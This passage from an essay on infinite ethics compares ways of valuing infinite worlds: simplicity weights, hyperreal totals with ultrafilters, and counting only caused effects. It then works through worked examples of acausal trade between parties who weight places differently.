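This method still depends on a rule for ranking the outcomes themselves. Suppose a trader can have either 1 unit at every second place for certain, or a 50% chance of 2 units at every place and otherwise nothing. Combined with Additivity, the method ranks the gamble at least as high as the certain option. If the chance drops slightly below 50%, the method no longer ranks the two options, although the gamble still offers almost twice as much per place on average. Wilkinson suggests replacing Additivity with a stronger rule, such as one based on growing regions.

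### Weighting places by simplicity

Another approach makes the totals finite by giving most places very little weight. The best-known version is UDASSA, whose first two letters stand for "universal distribution", another name for a simplicity prior. Choose a programming language, and let K(i) be the length in bits of the shortest program that picks out observer i. The value of a world is then

Σ 2^(−K(i)) · v(i)

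where v(i) is the value at observer i. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. (*On infinite ethics* illustrates the idea with numbered rooms, but the weights it uses add up to infinity, because they leave out the bits needed to mark where a room number ends.)

Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for the first, second and third copies. The total is 1 dollar if everyone defects and 10 dollars if everyone cooperates. A different language would change both totals in the same proportion, because each copy gets the same amount.

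For the compromise between A and B, the language can matter more. If civilizations of the two types alternate and a language puts an A civilization first, A's losses have a total weight of ⅔ and its gains a total weight of ⅓. The compromise is then worth ⅓·2 − ⅔·1 = 0 to A. If the language puts a B civilization first instead, the same compromise in the same universe is worth ⅔·2 − ⅓·1 = 1 to A.

According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that choosing Python over Ruby would affect whom he cares about. He calls the method arbitrary but thinks it is the best candidate for a simple utilitarian system because it avoids problems with infinities.

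Weighting places by program length keeps the total finite only if values don't grow too fast. If the first three places have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and are worth 2, 4 and 8 units, and the pattern continues, the weighted total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. *On infinite ethics* discusses the replies that a single moment of experience can't have unlimited value, or that more valuable moments take correspondingly longer programs to pick out and so get less weight. It suggests that these replies may only avoid the hypothetical case.

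A harder problem is that the weights change the agent's values even in a finite world. With weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, moving a happy person from the tenth place to the first makes their happiness count 512 times as much. In an infinite world where the first two people are happy and everyone else suffers just as intensely, the two happy people outweigh the infinitely many who suffer, because the weighted total is ¾ − ¼ = ½.

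### Hyperreal totals

The hyperreals, which Ord uses for the St. Petersburg gamble, also give values to infinite worlds. Nick Bostrom had described such an approach in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). The value of a world is the list of its running totals. If everyone defects, the list is (1, 2, 3, …), which Ord calls ω. If everyone cooperates, it is (10, 20, 30, …), or 10ω. The second list is larger at every position, so cooperation is better, and a probability p of universal cooperation is worth 10pω.

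Not every pair of lists is so easy to compare. If one list is larger at some positions and the other list at the rest, the answer depends on which positions count. An ultrafilter settles this by classifying every set of positions as large or not large, according to these rules:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- For any set of positions, either it or the set of remaining positions is large, but not both.
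- Any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large.

One list then represents a larger number than another if its entries are larger at a large set of positions.

The choice of ultrafilter matters when a compromise is close to break-even. Suppose A lists the civilizations in the order A, B, A, and then repeats the pattern forever. A loses 1, gains 2 and loses 1, so the running totals are

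−1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, …

The positions fall into three groups, one for each value. Exactly one group is large, but the rules don't determine which. Depending on the ultrafilter, A loses a unit from the compromise, gains a unit, or breaks even. The choice of ultrafilter can matter more if the population consists of longer and longer blocks of each type, as in the earlier example where the share of B kept swinging between about ⅕ and ⅘. It then determines whether the compromise is an infinite gain or an infinite loss.

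Two traders couldn't settle the matter by specifying an ultrafilter in their agreement, because no finite description picks one out. The proof that suitable ultrafilters exist uses the axiom of choice, which doesn't show how to construct one. Ord prefers to accept only the claims that hold for every ultrafilter. He shows that one stream of value is then better than another exactly when its running total eventually stays ahead. Comparing totals over growing regions gives the same rule for places along a line.

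Bargaining rules use the sizes of gains as well as their order, so hyperreal totals give traders information that a bare ranking does not. If each party gains a fixed multiple of ω, dividing by ω turns the infinite bargain into an ordinary one, to which Nash's rule applies. Hyperreal totals also count gains that become ever rarer, which averages miss. A deal that gives A one unit of utility at places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a long-run average gain of zero, but its total gain is about √ω, which is infinite.

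### Counting only what one causes

Bostrom also described a causal approach, in which an agent evaluates an act only by the value she causes. If L is the set of places her act can affect, she chooses the act with the largest

Σ [expected change in value at l], for l in L

In the dollar example, defecting causes a gain of $1 for the agent's values, while cooperating causes a gain of $10 for her partner's values and nothing for hers. Her choice doesn't cause what her copies and their partners do, so she defects. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges that counting only what a choice causes creates a special problem for evidential cooperation.

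An evidential decision theorist has little reason to adopt this approach, though, because she already rejects the view that only effects matter. She would need an independent reason to accept that view when the universe is infinite. The approach also keeps the sum finite only if an agent's effects are finite. *On infinite ethics* mentions the creation of new universes as one way they could be infinite.

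The table compares the rules on the dollar choice and on A's compromise in the order A, B, A. For growing regions, the civilizations lie in a row and the region starts at one end.

| Rule | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | A's compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing region with N copies | N | 10N | Not ranked |
| Simplicity weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1 | 10 | Loss of 1/7 |
| Hyperreal totals | ω | 10ω | −1, 0 or 1, depending on the ultrafilter |
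| Own effects only | 1 | 0 | Loss of 1 |

Better terms would give A a clearer answer. If each B civilization produced 2.1 units for A instead of 2, A would gain 0.1 units with every repetition of the pattern. The running total would eventually stay above zero, so A would gain when totals are compared over growing regions and on every ultrafilter. Under the simplicity weights in the table, A would still lose about 0.11 units, because it loses from the first civilization in the list.

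### Two traders with different weights

Traders who use simplicity weights may also disagree about a fair rate of exchange. Suppose Kim's civilizations occupy the odd-numbered places in an endless row, and Leo's occupy the even-numbered ones. Each civilization has one unit of resources, and a unit spent on the other party's goal produces b times as much as a unit spent on its own. Kim's programming language gives her places a total weight of ⅔ and Leo's places ⅓, while Leo's language gives his places ⅔ and Kim's ⅓.

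If Kim's civilizations each give up a share x of their resources and Leo's each give up a share y, their gains are

Kim: ⅓·b·y − ⅔·x

Leo: ⅓·b·x − ⅔·y

Kim therefore wants Leo to give more than 2/b units for each unit she gives, while Leo will give less than b/2.

| Value of b | Least Kim wants from Leo per unit | Most Leo will give per unit | Is there a deal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 | No |
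| 2 | 1 | 1 | Both only break even |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

When b is 1.5, the parties would produce 50% more by helping each other than by helping themselves. They still can't agree, because each thinks the places where they would make sacrifices matter twice as much as the places where they would receive help.

The general condition is simple. Let k be the weight Kim gives her own places divided by the weight she gives Leo's, and let m be the weight Leo gives his own places divided by the weight he gives Kim's. A deal that benefits both exists exactly when

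b² > k·m

If they use the same language, m is 1/k, and every b above 1 allows a deal, even if the language strongly favours one side. Using different languages can also help them trade. If each gave the other's places twice the weight of their own, k and m would both be ½, and they could trade whenever b was greater than ½. With b between ½ and 1, though, each would spend more on the other than the other received.

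A standard theorem about program length limits the disagreement. A program in one language can run in the other through a translator, so k·m is at most 2 to the power of the two translators' combined length in bits. At the dollar example's rate of b = 10, this guarantees a deal only if the translators total six bits or less, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. Translators between real programming languages are far longer. But the theorem gives only the worst case, and two languages may assign similar weights to large groups of places.

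### Trade between users of different rules

Suppose Leo instead compares totals in a growing region. Each place has one unit of resources, and without a deal half of it goes to Kim's goal and half to Leo's. They could agree that all resources at the 20 places with the most weight in Kim's language go to her goal, and all resources elsewhere go to his. With weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, Kim's utility rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999999. Leo loses half a unit at each of the 20 places and gains half a unit everywhere else. If the places lie in the order of Kim's weights, he breaks even at the 40th place and is ahead from the 41st on.

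Kim and Leo gain because they care about different places, just as U and B gained because they cared about universes of different sizes. But under Nash's rule this bargain has no best finite cutoff, as in the earlier bargain over an endless list of outcomes. If Kim gets the first n places, her gain is ½ − 2⁻ⁿ and Leo's hyperreal gain is ω/2 − n. Giving Kim one more place always raises the product of the gains, because her small improvement is multiplied by Leo's infinite gain, while Leo loses only one unit. Stopping at n = 20, however, leaves Kim's gain less than a millionth of a unit below its limit of ½.

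The parties also need to know more about each other than traders who can talk do. Leo's civilizations in the first 20 places have to predict which language Kim uses and recognize that they live in places she cares about. If they guess wrong, they make the sacrifice in places to which she gives almost no weight. An agent who counts only the effects she causes herself is an even worse partner, because she expects no return from an acausal deal, so she has no reason to do her part.

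### Is infinite ethics everyone's problem?

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* bases its claim that infinity is everyone's problem on impossibility results about infinite worlds. One result, from *On infinite ethics*, compares two worlds that contain the same endless line of people. Every fourth person has a good life in the first world, and every second person does in the second, including everyone who does in the first. By the Pareto principle, the second world is better. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many others, so we can pair the good lives in the two worlds one-to-one, and the other lives too. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the worlds are equally good.

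That conflict doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. Anyone who ranks the two worlds has to reject either the Pareto principle or the principle that people are interchangeable. A virtue ethicist who could choose between the two worlds would face the same conflict.

Anders Sandberg and David Manheim argued in 2021 that choices involving infinite totals don't arise, because the value at stake in anyone's decisions has a finite upper limit unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways. Nothing travels faster than light, which limits how much of the universe anyone can reach, and physics also limits how much information a finite region can hold.

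If Sandberg and Manheim are right about what people can cause, a causal decision theorist can largely ignore infinite ethics, because her options differ at only finitely many places. But a limit on what she can cause doesn't restrict how many agents choose as she does. Wilkinson notes that the problems of infinite value may not arise if only a finite part of the universe lies within our causal future, but that they may still arise for someone who uses evidential decision theory to make moral decisions. Sandberg and Manheim's argument would therefore make infinity a problem more specific to evidential cooperation.

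The causal decision theorist can't entirely avoid the problem, because she can't be certain that physics or causal decision theory is right. *On infinite ethics* argues that even someone who dislikes "funky science" and "funky decision theory" should give both some probability. If her utility is unbounded, a small probability of infinite stakes is enough to recreate the problem. But for her the infinite stakes are only remote possibilities, whereas someone who cooperates with infinitely many correlated agents faces them in every choice.
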